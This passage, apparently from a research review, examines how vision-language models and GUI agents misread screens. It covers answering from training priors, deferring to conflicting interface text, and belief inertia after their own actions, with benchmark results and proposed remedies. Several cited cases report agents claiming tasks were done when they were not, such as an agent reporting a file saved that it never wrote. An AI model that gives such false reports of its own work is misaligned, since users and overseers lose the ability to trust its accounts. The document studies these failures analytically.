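Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models follow the image by default, and they cite *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) for similar behaviour. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues try to explain why a model shown a blue banana says "yellow". The two groups examined different cases from the same dataset, so they disagree less than this suggests. Even by the doubtful logit measure, the altered colour scored higher in 58–96% of cases across the ten models Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested. Both studies therefore support the view that models follow the image by default for colour.

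Qwen2.5-VL 3B, like the 7B version, named most altered colours correctly but got almost all the altered counts wrong, so it does not default to either the image or its prior for every kind of question.

The heads that Lietzow and colleagues found may play no part in the counting errors. The researchers kept only pictures on which a model correctly named the colour shown, so they excluded every case in which it gave the usual answer to a question about the particular object. Models make this same error on five-legged dogs. In the experiments, the models used the prior because the question called for it, but a question about "this animal" doesn't. The researchers suggest asking both kinds of question about both kinds of picture, to separate the effect of the wording from that of the conflict between picture and prior.

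Once the model has recognized a dog, the same heads may supply the usual number even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Five of the nine promoting heads in Qwen2.5-VL 3B are in layers 26 and 27, close to the jump that Zhou and colleagues measured. This is weak evidence for the idea, because many kinds of answer may form at that depth.

The prior may also determine the answer without any special heads. Every patch of a blue strawberry shows that it is blue, whereas a model has to combine several patches to find that a dog has five legs. If the combined evidence reaches the last token only weakly, the usual number will remain the most likely answer even if nothing suppresses the visual information. This explanation better fits the small shift in odds that Zhou and colleagues measured, and it would also help explain why extra attention to the legs has so little effect.

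Removing the promoting heads while asking about five-legged dogs would help to decide between the two explanations. If these heads supply the usual number, accuracy should rise sharply. If the visual evidence is too faint, the model should keep answering "four" or start giving scattered wrong numbers. None of these studies ran that test, although Zhou and colleagues studied counting in two of the Qwen models that Lietzow and colleagues examined. Outside researchers can't run it on the leading commercial models because they have no access to the internal states.

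## Controlled tests on software screens

A screen can contradict a model's expectations in ordinary use, as when a user asks an agent to turn on a setting that is already on, whereas someone has to draw or edit a picture to create such a conflict. Researchers can also establish the true interface state in advance and vary only the instruction, the interface text or the layout.

### Switches that may already be on

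In *See, Think, Act*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) introduced the state control benchmark, which tests this case. They collected phone screenshots containing a switch, a checkbox or a similar control and wrote two instructions for each. For example, if Wi-Fi is on, one instruction is to turn it off, which requires clicking the switch. The other is to turn it on, which requires marking the task as completed without clicking. Because the screenshot is the same for both, an agent that ignores the switch's state must get one of them wrong. The test set has 8,184 items, half of each kind.

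An action is an exact match if it is the right kind and, for a click, lands inside the correct control's outline or very close to it. The table shows the three commercial models and the open models with the highest and lowest exact-match scores.

| Model | Chose to click when the switch needed changing (%) | Clicked and hit the switch (%) | Clicked although the switch was already right (%) | Exact match overall (%) |
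|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.91 | 15.30 | 36.14 | 37.05 |
| GPT-4o | 97.04 | 6.60 | 48.83 | 27.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.85 | 21.87 | 60.14 | 30.25 |
| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 96.21 | 53.89 | 20.67 | 66.42 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 98.51 | 52.10 | 64.10 | 43.95 |

All three commercial models stayed below 40%. An agent that marked every task as completed without looking at the screen would score 50%.

### Poor aim, misreading and the habit of clicking

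An agent can fail this test because it misreads the switch, misses it when clicking, or tends to click regardless of the switch's state. *FineState-Bench* (2026), a newer test of whether agents can set controls to an exact value, criticizes earlier robustness tests for not separating causes like these. The state control benchmark's results do allow a rough separation.

Poor aim explains most of the low scores. With perfect aim, GPT-5's exact match would have been 75.35% instead of 37.05%, so about 61% of its errors come from clicks in the wrong place. The share is 62% for GPT-4o and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers gave these models a prompt written for a different agent, which may have made their aim worse. Aim has little to do with whether a model answers from expectation, so the choice between clicking and stopping is more informative.

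When choosing whether to click a switch or stop, all nine agents in the study leaned towards clicking. GPT-5 clicked 36.14% of the switches that were already in the requested state, but wrongly stopped on only 2.79% of those it had to change. An agent that misread switches at random and then acted on its reading would make both mistakes about equally often.

The models' clicks depended partly on the screen. GPT-5 clicked 56 percentage points more often when the switch needed changing than when it didn't, and the difference was 39 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34 for OS-Atlas-7B. A model that ignored the screen would have clicked equally often in both cases.

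When an agent is asked to turn on a setting that is already on, clicking is the equivalent of the usual answer. People mostly ask for this when the setting is off, and an agent's training examples presumably end with a click, so the agent can usually be right without checking. This is the closest parallel on a screen to the five-legged dog. But a needless click doesn't show whether the agent thought the switch was off or just acted on the request.

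Wu and colleagues added an instruction to pay attention to the switch's state. The rate of needless clicks fell from 36.14% to 15.00% for GPT-5, from 48.83% to 25.88% for GPT-4o and from 60.14% to 33.06% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate at which the models chose to click when they should fell by less than 5 points. Since the instruction did not reveal the state, the models must have been able to read many of the switches they had been clicking needlessly.

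The paper's conclusion that prompting brings no fundamental improvement is fair for exact match, where GPT-5 still scored only 46.35% because of poor aim, but it understates the effect on needless clicks. Comparable instructions for altered photographs raised accuracy by only about 2 to 4 points.

Six open agents were also told the true state of the switch. Their average rate of needless clicks fell only from 40.5% to 32.8%, though it should have fallen to almost zero if misreading were the main cause. Qwen-2-VL-72B's rate dropped from 20.67% to 7.70%, so it had probably misread many of those switches or not checked them. OS-Atlas-7B's rate barely changed, from 64.10% to 61.73%.

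Telling OS-Atlas-7B to pay attention to the state cut its rate of needless clicks to 43.57%, so added text did affect it. The model apparently failed to conclude that a switch already in the requested state needs no click. Wu and colleagues did not run this test on the commercial models, so it is less certain how much of those models' error comes from misreading and how much from habit. The researchers later trained agents to explicitly compare the current state with the requested one, which nearly eliminated the needless clicks.

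Qwen-2-VL-72B and GLM-4V labelled the switches, and the researchers kept only the items on which both models agreed. When the researchers checked 200 items by hand, 91% of the state labels were right. A correct click counts as needless if the label is wrong, so label errors could account for several percentage points of the rates above. Qwen-2-VL-72B's score may also be too high because its own labels helped determine the answers. A search in October 2026 found no scores on this benchmark for newer models.

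### Reading a control and judging a finished task

*GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) marked the relevant part of the screen, so models didn't have to find it themselves, and asked multiple-choice questions about it. Even with this help, on questions about interface state, such as whether a switch is on or a button is disabled, o3 was right only 83% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 81%, GPT-5-chat 79% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 75%.

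Models that read the screen correctly still usually failed to carry out the related task. The researchers turned 39 questions into practical tasks, and no model completed more than 20% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly. The researchers attribute this mainly to imprecise clicking.

At least one of the reading errors looks like an answer from expectation. A screenshot of Safari shows a panel about new features on top of a grid of icons. Asked whether the panel blocks the icons, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly said yes and justified its answer by how such windows work in standard interface design. The example isn't clear-cut, however, because a still picture can't show whether an icon would respond to a click.

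Shi and colleagues also showed models a series of screenshots and asked whether a task was complete. One task was to remove the app Freeform from the Dock, the row of app icons on a Mac, but the screenshots showed a different app being removed. o3, GPT-5-chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro all answered that the task was complete and that Freeform was gone. This resembles the agent that reports a saved file while the save dialog is still open, and the phone agents in *MobiFlow* (2026) that carried on as if a page had changed after an action that did nothing.

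The four commercial models named above answered 68% to 70% of these completion questions correctly, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as options. Some of the unfinished cases are successful runs with the last screenshot removed. In these cases, the history points to success but the final screen doesn't yet show it, which is quite close to a counterfactual image. The published scores don't separate wrong "yes" answers from wrong "no" answers, so they don't show whether the models lean towards reporting success.

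Newer models also make many mistakes about how one screen changes into another. In *EvoGUI* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the highest main score, 60.4%, on a scale where random guessing scores zero. The researchers limited screenshots to 512 pixels on the longer side, so some errors may come from details too small to read.

### When the interface text contradicts the screen

Many agents receive interface text together with the screenshot, and the two can disagree. To find out which one models follow, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, assembled 735 items from websites, phones and desktop programs. In the main test, which uses 120 web pages, they left the screenshot unchanged and replaced one piece of text in the page's code with another phrase from the same page. In one item, a highlighted control is labeled "Reservations" on the screen and "Budget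 Truck" in the code, and the model has to choose between the two.

Each model also answered the same questions from the screenshot alone. This matters because a model that can't read the control has good reason to rely on the code. The Perception-Fusion Gap leaves such items out:

Perception-Fusion Gap = items read correctly from pixels alone but lost to the conflicting text ÷ all items read correctly from pixels alone

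GPT-5.4 read 111 of the 120 items correctly from the screenshot. When the researchers added the conflicting text, it followed the text on 57 of those 111 items (51%). It followed the text on 66 items in total, so it must also have followed it on all nine items it had not read correctly.

| Model | Read correctly from pixels alone (%) | Followed the conflicting text (%) | Perception-Fusion Gap (%) |
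|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93 | 55 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 72 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 90 | 61 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86 | 41 | 30 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85 | 77 | 71 |
| InternVL3-8B | 89 | 79 | 75 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92 | 51 | 45 |

A model might pass the first test by guessing from the rest of the page, so the researchers showed the four open models only a tight crop of the control. They then recalculated the gap for the items the models read correctly in the crop, and it changed by at most 6 points. The larger and newer Qwen3-VL-30B had more than twice the gap of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

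The problem occurs mainly with written text. When the interface text wrongly described an icon, image or switch on a phone as a text label, five of the seven models answered from the screen 80% to 98% of the time. The exceptions were GPT-5.4-nano and OS-Atlas-7B, an agent trained on interface elements. These items test only what kind of control is on the screen, not whether a switch is on or off, so the study doesn't show what an agent would do if the interface text gave the wrong setting.

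Two people completed a sample of 120 items with the same screenshots and interface text. They followed the conflicting text 3% of the time overall and 5% of the time on the sample's 40 web pages. The comparison with the models may favour the people somewhat, because the paper describes their task as picking the value on the screen, while the models received a prompt that favoured neither source.

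### What makes models follow the text

Zhang and colleagues used ablation to find out which part of the text matters. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they zeroed the input for the tokens that spelled the conflicting value and left the rest of the page's text in place. The model switched to the value on the screen in 63% of the cases where it had followed the text. Zeroing the same number of random text tokens changed only 3% of the answers. The effect was weaker in InternVL3-8B, at 30% compared with 8% for random tokens.

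Unsurprisingly, a model stops copying a value that has disappeared. The cases that did not switch are harder to explain, since the screenshot still showed the correct value. The model may have found the wrong value elsewhere on the page, because the researchers had taken it from there.

The researchers also measured how sensitive the answers were to the image tokens and found some sensitivity in every case where a model followed the text. They conclude that the model processed the visual evidence and then overrode it. The test with the screenshot alone supports this conclusion better, because almost any input has some influence on a model's output.

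The researchers could not access GPT-5.4's internal states, so they varied its prompt. Putting the screenshot before the text reduced the share of answers that followed the text from 55% to 24%. Telling the model that the screenshot was the authoritative source cut its Perception-Fusion Gap from 51% to 5%.

GPT-5.4 can therefore read the screen and use what it reads, but it often relies on the text when it isn't told which source to prefer. This is understandable, since the model can't detect that someone has edited the text. However, a similar instruction about which source to prefer did little when the researchers compared remedies for agents that had to click an item from a list.

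### Stale text from live pages

Deliberate edits might produce conflicts that never occur in practice, so Zhang and colleagues also collected natural ones from 38 live websites. They saved a page's code, waited for a ticker, clock or counter to update, and then took the screenshot. Agent software can create the same mismatch if it captures the code and the screenshot at different moments.

The four open models followed the stale text 38% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) to 88% (InternVL3-8B) of the time. These figures come from 42 items on 11 sites, so they are imprecise. When the text was a description of the element, such as a tooltip, the models followed it at most 8% of the time.

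The difference is likely because an old price looks like a current one, while a tooltip doesn't look like an answer to the question. A model also can't easily tell which of two prices is newer. This test did not include GPT-5.4, but on the edited pages, a cue that the text was stale cut the share of that model's answers that followed the text from 55% to 8%.

Interface text can also list elements that are no longer on the screen. In a test with 114 such phone elements, which two people agreed were absent, three of the four open models reported them as visible 75% to 99% of the time. Qwen3-VL-30B did so only 19% of the time, although it was among the models most easily misled by web text.

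Even without the misleading text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected that an element was missing from the screenshot only 45% of the time. When it did detect the absence, adding the interface text made it report the element as visible in 98% of those cases.

### From a wrong belief to a failed task

The researchers then gave three open models short web tasks of up to six clicks. At the first step, they swapped the correct element's interface text with another element's. From the second step on, the text matched the screen again, so an agent could in principle notice its mistake and correct it.

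Agents whose first click had followed the false text still succeeded 41% to 63% of the time in tasks that normally took one step, but at most 3% of the time in tasks that took two or more.

This doesn't prove that the agents failed to notice the mistake, because they might have seen it but been unable to undo it. Thirty of the 62 episodes per model came from one kind of task, clicking buttons in a given order, and Zhang and colleagues describe the mechanism as committing to a branch that can't be undone. Asking the agents to describe the screen after the wrong click would have shown whether they had noticed the mistake.

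The results also depend on how an agent specifies its target. On phone screens, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the false text 11% of the time when it had to give screen coordinates, 90% when it gave an element's position in a list and 98% when it gave the element's text. But with coordinates, it made errors on 43% of items even when the text was correct.

An agent that has to pick from a list with swapped labels can hardly avoid the wrong element, so its wrong clicks overstate how often it treated the text as correct. Still, treating the text as correct seems to make a wrong click more likely. When GPT-5.4 chose from such a list, it clicked the wrong element 65% of the time if its stated answer had followed the text and 26% of the time if its answer had followed the screen.

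### Supplied text is not a prior

These results show that models defer to text in their input, not that they rely on a prior from training. Training can teach a model that dogs normally have four legs, but it gives the model no reason to expect an unnamed control on a web page to be called "Budget Truck".

The results for unreadable controls support this. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the relevant region and gave no interface text, two open models chose correctly 54% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also planned to measure the prior directly by covering the region and removing the text, but they report no results for that condition.

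In both failures, the model's answer follows a source that is usually right instead of an image that people can read clearly. The answer looks plausible, and the problem goes unnoticed as long as the source and the image agree, which they nearly always do.

Errors caused by conflicting interface text are easier to reverse than errors in counting the legs of a five-legged dog. Removing the false value or telling the model that the screenshot is authoritative restores many of the correct answers. The dog image has no false text to remove, and instructions hardly helped. Researchers also know that the model can read the screen in the interface tests, whereas it often can't count the dog's legs correctly under any conditions.

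The switch test falls somewhere in between. A request to turn on Wi-Fi is in the input, but it doesn't state that Wi-Fi is off, so the expectation that such requests call for a click has to come from training. An agent's record of its own steps may also combine with an expectation from training, but none of these experiments varied that record, so its influence on how an agent reads the screen is an inference.

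### Moved buttons and unusual layouts

The closest software equivalent of a counterfactual image would be a familiar program in which one thing contradicts what users expect, such as a bin icon that saves a file or a setting that is off by default when it is normally on. A search in October 2026 found no test with swapped icon meanings or unusual defaults. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) also notes that existing robustness tests focus on artificial or temporary changes and largely neglect lasting differences between users' interfaces.

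The closest available test is in *GUI-Perturbed*, by Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026). They took 390 steps from tasks on saved web pages, changed the pages' appearance and asked three related models with seven billion parameters to click a particular element. One version shuffled and restyled the buttons, another showed the page at 70% of its normal size, and a third used smaller text.

Shuffling and restyling changed whether the click was correct in 14.9% of 4,680 comparisons. But accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points, because 378 clicks went from right to wrong and 320 went from wrong to right. Only one of the 12 individual tests showed a statistically significant drop. If the models had been clicking where they expected a button to be, accuracy should have fallen much further.

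This is some evidence against a strong reliance on usual positions, but the test is mild. Many of the instructions named the button, so the model could look for its label. Few web pages have a button order so fixed that shuffling it would contradict a firm expectation. The models had much more trouble when the instruction described the target by its position, as in "the button above X". Such instructions lowered accuracy by 27 to 56 points on the unaltered pages, which suggests weak spatial understanding rather than reliance on expectation.

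Shrinking the page lowered accuracy more consistently, by 3 to 8 points. Wang, Sikka and colleagues observed some clicks that landed where the target would have been at normal size, and they infer that the models had memorized positions, but they don't report how many clicks did so. A simpler explanation for the overall drop is that smaller elements are easier to miss, since an element at 70% of its width and height has only about half its original area.

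A single example in *Hi-Agent* (2025) looks more like reliance on a remembered layout. DigiRL, a phone agent whose training always began on the home screen, had to start from the list of all apps instead. It failed to find the Chrome browser and repeatedly opened Contacts. The example doesn't show whether DigiRL clicked where Chrome used to be or failed to recognize the Chrome icon in the new list.

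*Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) warns designers that agents often struggle when equivalent controls move or look different. The small net effect of shuffling in *GUI-Perturbed* only weakly supports that warning. Access to interface text doesn't guarantee stable performance. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), visual disturbances reduced performance by 41.4% for an agent that used both page code and screenshots. The paper treats its comparisons between agents as exploratory because the agents differed in many ways at once.

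A button can also move after the agent receives its screenshot, so a click on the old position isn't always a misreading. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) includes tasks of this kind. One task, in which a notification soon disappears, has a version where time stops while the model thinks and another where it keeps running. If the notification lasts four seconds, a click after 5.1 seconds succeeds in the paused version and fails in the live one. An agent that fails only in the live version was too slow, while one that also fails in the paused version has misread the screen or chosen the wrong action.

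## What records of agents at work show

Controlled tests show that a model can overlook what is on the screen when an instruction or the interface text suggests something different, but not how often this happens when an agent works through a whole task. To find out, researchers examine records of agents' runs and sort the failures by type. These records may include the screenshots, the model's written reasoning and its actions. Agents misjudge the screen in many of them, but each error usually has several possible explanations.

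### How often agents misread the screen

Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, had GPT-5.4-mini attempt 316 desktop tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate real programs. At each step, the model received the instruction, the current screenshot and up to three earlier screenshots with the actions that followed them. It had at most 50 steps per task and scored 18.3%. A language model then read the records and gave each failed task every label that applied.

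| Label | Meaning | Share of all tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive failure | Misunderstands the goal, the next step or whether the task is finished | 82.6 |
| Visual state misunderstanding | Misreads the visible screen, for example by treating an open dialog as closed | 73.1 |
| Hidden operation blindness | Fails to find a command that is out of sight, for example in a menu | 67.1 |
| Grounding error | Chooses the right target but misses it | 27.5 |

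The four rates add up to 250%, so failed tasks received an average of 2.5 labels each. One misreading anywhere in a task was enough for the visual label, so the 73.1% is a share of failed tasks, not of screens. An agent that misread 2.6% of screens would misread at least one in 73% of 50-step tasks. On AgentNetBench, a set of recorded tasks, the judge labelled individual actions and gave the visual label to 45.1% of GPT-5.4-mini's. That test marks an action as wrong if it differs from the recorded one, so the figure may include some reasonable alternatives.

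Many of the OSWorld tasks would probably have failed even without a misreading. Choi and colleagues also ran a version of the agent that retrieves cropped pictures from earlier runs and checks for errors. With this version, the visual label applied to 102 tasks instead of 231, but the agent completed only about 28 more.

These labels don't separate expectation from other causes. The judge's instructions list "cognitive failure", which includes assuming that a failed action succeeded, and "visual state misunderstanding", which includes believing that a visible dialog is gone. An agent that overlooks a dialog after clicking Save could receive either label or both. In one OSWorld task, an agent that had to stream a video in the media player VLC opened the right dialog, missed the Play button and wrongly assumed that it had finished. The agent may have expected to succeed, but it may also have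 misread the screen after the click or not checked it.

The labels also depend on which model is the judge. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors of phone agents into eight types, including "screenshot state", which means misjudging the condition of the screen as a whole. It then compares three judge models on examples that experts had already labelled. Gemini 3 named a type that the experts had also marked in 81.4% of cases, Seed 1.8 in 68.8% and Qwen3-VL in 60.0%. When the judges estimated how often the small agent GUI-Owl-7B made an error of any type, their estimates for the same outputs were 54.46%, 39.02% and 41.77%. These are not rates for ordinary use, because the questions were chosen for how often agents fail them.

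Qwen2.5-VL-7B's most common perception error was confusing how elements relate to one another, rather than misjudging the whole screen. Another of its errors looks more like an answer from expectation. Asked to return to the previous screen, it reported a back arrow in the bottom-left corner, where many Android phones show one but this screen did not. Jin and colleagues used tasks recorded in advance, in which the next screenshot doesn't depend on what the model does, so their data can't show an agent misreading the result of its own failed action.

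### When the software misinforms the model

An agent can also misjudge the screen because the surrounding software gives the model wrong or incomplete information. In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 40 open-source agents, looking for failures in the parts that capture the screen, carry out actions and report the results.

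The researchers started from about 2,000 problem reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and narrowed these to 208 candidates. They examined the discussion and the fix for reports that developers had already closed. For the others, they wrote 62 test tasks and ran each one 20 times. This confirmed 99 defects. They then searched the other agents for the same mistakes, which brought the total to 335 failures. Three of the researchers labelled each failure independently and initially agreed on 95% of the labels.

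| Stage | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observing the screen | 88 | A tool reports a screen size of 1920 × 1080 whatever the real size |
| Choosing the next step | 104 | Taking a screenshot closes a drop-down list, and the agent keeps reopening it |
| Carrying out the action | 82 | The software turns a 200-pixel scroll into a 500-pixel one |
| Reporting the result | 61 | The software reports success before the screen has updated |

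The 88 observation failures include more than misread screenshots. Judging by the averages that Shao and colleagues give, about 39 came from linking a target to the wrong place on the screen, and about 14 from leaving out part of the interface state, such as a column visible only after scrolling. In the remaining 35 or so, the agent accepted a claim or a target without checking that it was real. For example, an agent called gemini-browser reported saving a file that it had not written.

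Shao and colleagues classify that case as a missing check in the software. Choi and colleagues' judge would probably have labeled it a cognitive failure. Both descriptions can be correct, because the model made a false claim and the software accepted it without checking.

The 335 failures also can't show how often models misread a correct screenshot, because the researchers confirmed a failure only if they found a mistake in the software. But the failures do provide other explanations for what looks like a model's error. In 119 of them, the agent did something wrong without a crash or error message, so someone who read only the model's output could easily blame the model.

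### Habits from familiar programs

Some records show agents relying on what they learned in training. In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people used an agent based on GPT-5 on their own computers for three weeks, giving it 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs. The model received a screenshot, the interface text and the recent steps. Four annotators performed each task themselves, then reviewed the agent's records and marked every type of failure that applied. Their agreement was good, at 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

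GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the commands. In 102 of the 597 failures, the annotators found that it had followed a learned procedure instead of the interface on screen. For example, when a user wanted to insert a comment in Word, the model followed Microsoft's published instructions and looked for the Review tab, although the command was available under Home. In 68 cases it chose a common option over the one requested, such as "Normal" or "Narrow" margins when the user had asked for custom ones. More often, the agent's action had no basis in the interface (147 cases), such as naming a control that did not exist, or it failed to find a command hidden in a menu or dialog (128 cases).

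The researchers later ran the same commands with four other models. The annotators marked reliance on a learned procedure in 8.1% of all GPT-5 attempts and 4.6% of the other models' attempts, and reliance on a common option in 5.4% and 3.2%. GPT-5 was the most successful of the five models, yet it relied on habit more often than the other four did on average. Similarly, the larger models in VLMBias gave more of the usual answers and fewer scattered ones. However, the four models compared with GPT-5 may have failed for other reasons before a habit could matter.

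These cases show that learned expectations affect what agents do, but not necessarily what they read. An agent can go to the Review tab out of habit without believing anything false about the Home tab. Some agents in the switch tests likewise clicked a switch after being told it was already in the requested state.

The records also contain the opposite kind of error. One agent, asked to create a new sheet in Excel, succeeded but kept adding sheets. An agent that assumed its actions had worked would have stopped after the first one.

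### Acting as if a menu were still open

An agent's stated reason for an action sometimes reveals a false belief about the screen. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that try to undo a mistake by returning a program to an earlier state. If the attempt fails, the agent continues from a screen that differs from the one it meant to restore.

In one run, an agent had to change a document's font to Times New Roman. After a failed attempt, a terminal window covered the document and the font list was no longer visible. The agent still scrolled down to find the font, explaining that the list was open. Bang and colleagues call this a state tracking failure. It is stronger evidence than the VLC case because the agent's description contradicted the screenshot. The expectation probably came from the agent's record of earlier steps, since nothing in training would suggest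 that a font list is open behind a terminal window.

The records also describe agents that paid too much attention to the screen. In another run, the pointer happened to be on an alignment button after the failed restoration, and the agent clicked it immediately without first selecting the text.

### A save that did not happen

The cause is hard to find. Suppose, for example, that a user asks an agent to save a report under the same name as an existing file.

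1. The screenshot shows the finished report and the chosen name. The model notes that clicking Save will complete the task and outputs the click.
2. The controlling program performs the click and adds it to the record of steps.
3. The word processor opens a dialog asking whether to replace the existing file. It will not write anything until it gets an answer.
4. The controlling program takes a new screenshot and passes it to the model with the record of steps.
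5. The model reports that it has saved the file and marks the task as finished.

The old file is still on the disk. At least five causes could lead to the same false report.

| Possible cause | What happened | Trace it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation of success | The model received a clear picture of the dialog but reported the usual result | The dialog is sharp in the image the model received, and the model reports it when shown that image without the history |
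| Screenshot taken too early | The program captured the screen before the dialog appeared | The dialog is missing from that screenshot but visible in the next one or in a screen recording |
| Illegible detail | The dialog was too small or blurred for the model to read | The model fails to read the dialog even without the history, but succeeds with an enlarged copy |
| State that is not displayed | Another window hid the dialog | No screenshot shows a problem, but the file on the disk has not changed |
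| Stale interface text | The interface text still described the screen before the click | The text and the screenshot disagree, and the model reports the dialog when the text is removed |

Several of these causes have counterparts in real software. Shao and colleagues found premature reports of success and similar timing faults in 8 of the 40 agents. One of them, cua, reported a key press as successful before the system had finished drawing the result, so the next screenshot still showed the old screen.

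Another agent, UI-TARS-desktop, lacked information about which window would receive its click. It typed a WhatsApp message and clicked the Send button where the screenshot correctly showed it, but the click landed on the agent's own transparent status window, which lay on top, so the message was never sent.

Two more explanations are possible. The software might wrongly report to the model that the action worked, as in the browser agent skyvern, where one function reported every action as completed without checking the page again. Or the model might read the dialog correctly and stop anyway. Kodandaram and colleagues describe an agent that, when asked to save a Word file as a PDF, opened the export page and chose the right format but never clicked the final Save button. They interpret this as a failure to recognize which click makes the change take effect, which can happen even when the model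 reads the screen correctly.

### Why records rarely identify the cause

A screen recording is not enough to rule out an early screenshot, because the dialog may have appeared a fraction of a second after the capture. The record has to contain the image the model received, at the size the model received it. If the software shrank the screenshot first, a full-size copy in the log will make the dialog look clearer than it was in the model's input. To rule out stale interface text, the record also has to contain the text the model received.

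Even a complete record doesn't always show why a model made an error. If the image plainly shows the dialog and the interface text lists it, the model may have followed its expectation, lost the detail in its image encoder or misunderstood the dialog. Written reasoning such as "The file has been saved" fits all three explanations. More detailed reasoning can also follow the expectation, as when a model in CDH-Bench wrote out a count of five fingers on a hand that had six.

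Studying only failed tasks also leaves out most of the errors that agents noticed and corrected, so an agent that rarely overlooks a failed click can seem to do so often. Calculating a bias rate requires every click that visibly failed, plus some successful clicks to check whether the agent reports failures that did not occur.

### The same screenshot with and without the history

An experiment can separate the effect of the history from most other causes. Researchers would ask the model a neutral question about the screenshot with the open dialog, such as what text appears in the window in the middle of the screen. They would ask once with the screenshot alone and once with the record of earlier steps added, keeping everything else the same.

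If the model reads the dialog correctly without the history but incorrectly with it, the history caused the error. If it fails both times, the image may be unclear to it, or it may have a prior that doesn't depend on the history. If it succeeds both times, the agent probably read the dialog correctly and then made a bad decision. Results over many dialogs could be reported in the same form as the Perception-Fusion Gap, with the history in place of the conflicting interface text.

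A few controls would make the result easier to interpret. An unrelated record of the same length would show whether any extra text distracts the model. Screenshots of successful saves would show whether the history helps when it is accurate, as it should by Bayes' rule. The questions would also need to be about something visible, because nobody can tell from a single screenshot whether an Excel sheet is new.

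It would also help to use two versions of the history, one listing only the click on Save and the other adding the model's remark that this completes the task. If the click alone causes the error, the model must be supplying the expected result from its training. If the error appears only when the remark is included, the model is relying on text in its input, much as agents do with false interface text.

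Bang and colleagues varied the history they gave an agent that was trying to restore an earlier state, but they measured completed tasks, not what the agent read. With Qwen3.5-9B, the success rate was 44.3% when the history stopped at the state the agent had to restore, 40.5% when it also included the later mistakes, 40.2% with no history, and 39.4% with no recovery attempt. Each rate is the average of three runs. The mistaken steps may have misled the model about the current screen, or they may just have made its input longer. The multi-step tests with conflicting interface text have a similar limitation.

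### Belief inertia in agents that read text

The closest experiment to the one described above is in *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents in ALFWorld, a simulated home described to them only in text. An agent might read that there is a knife on the table and then keep looking for a knife.

The researchers collected 100 cases in which an agent ignored what it had just read. The agents had learned the tasks either from examples or by trial and error with rewards. For each case, the researchers wrote a yes/no question about the ignored fact and asked the agent before the action, after the action but before its result, and after the result.

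They measured the answer from the model's logits for "yes" and "no":

belief value = (yes − no with the history) − (yes − no without any history)

Subtracting the second term removes any general tendency to answer that question one way. The researchers then reversed the sign if the true answer was "no", so a positive value always means a correct belief. Suppose the true answer is "yes". With the history, the logits are 2 for "yes" and 5 for "no", a difference of −3. Without the history, they are 1 and 2, a difference of −1. The belief value is −3 − (−1) = −2, so the agent leans towards the wrong answer.

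Before the action, the average value was close to zero. After the action, but before the agent had read the result, it became strongly negative. Reading the result raised it only slightly. Wang, Leong and colleagues call this belief inertia. The agents had formed an expectation from their own action, and text contradicting that expectation did little to change it. An illegible image can't be the reason, because the agents read the result in plain words.

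The effect may be less general than it looks, because the researchers selected cases in which the agent had ignored new information. It is hardly surprising that the agent's belief stayed wrong in those cases. Asking the same questions in cases where the agent did take in the new information would show whether a strong expectation makes it more likely to ignore such information.

In a further test, the researchers added a description of the true state to the end of the history. The agents' beliefs became correct and the agents completed more tasks, so they could act on the information once they accepted it. But the description also repeated what they had overlooked, and repetition alone might have helped.

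The experiment makes it more plausible that a computer-use agent could click Save and then overlook a clearly visible dialog, because an agent's own action can create an expectation that persists despite contrary evidence. Applying the result to screens is still an inference, since a model may give more or less weight to a dialog in an image than to a sentence about a knife, and the 100 cases can't show which.

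## Trials of remedies for computer-use agents

The agents in ALFWorld dropped their false beliefs when the researchers told them the true state. In ordinary use nobody tells an agent the true state, so most remedies for computer-use agents are meant to obtain a description of it from the screen or from the software itself. Several raise the task completion rate, but few of the trials show whether the agents also read the screen more accurately.

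### Training agents to name the state first

Wu and colleagues designed state-aware reasoning (StaR) for the switches that agents often click needlessly. Before acting, the agent writes out three steps.

1. It names the current state of the switch from the screenshot.
2. It names the state the user wants.
3. It compares the two, then clicks if they differ and marks the task as completed if they match.

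The researchers trained four open agents to reason this way, using 73,652 examples from the same pool as the test items and recorded tasks from three other datasets. They also gave the untrained agents a prompt that described the three steps.

| Agent | Needless clicks, untrained (%) | With the prompt (%) | After training (%) | Exact match, untrained (%) | With the prompt (%) | After training (%) |
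|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-7B | 64.10 | 49.62 | 3.52 | 43.95 | 50.07 | 79.72 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 48.29 | 27.54 | 3.45 | 47.45 | 62.89 | 77.86 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 30.69 | 30.28 | 2.54 | 64.08 | 64.43 | 79.00 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 39.15 | 23.68 | 3.67 | 53.57 | 60.92 | 77.60 |

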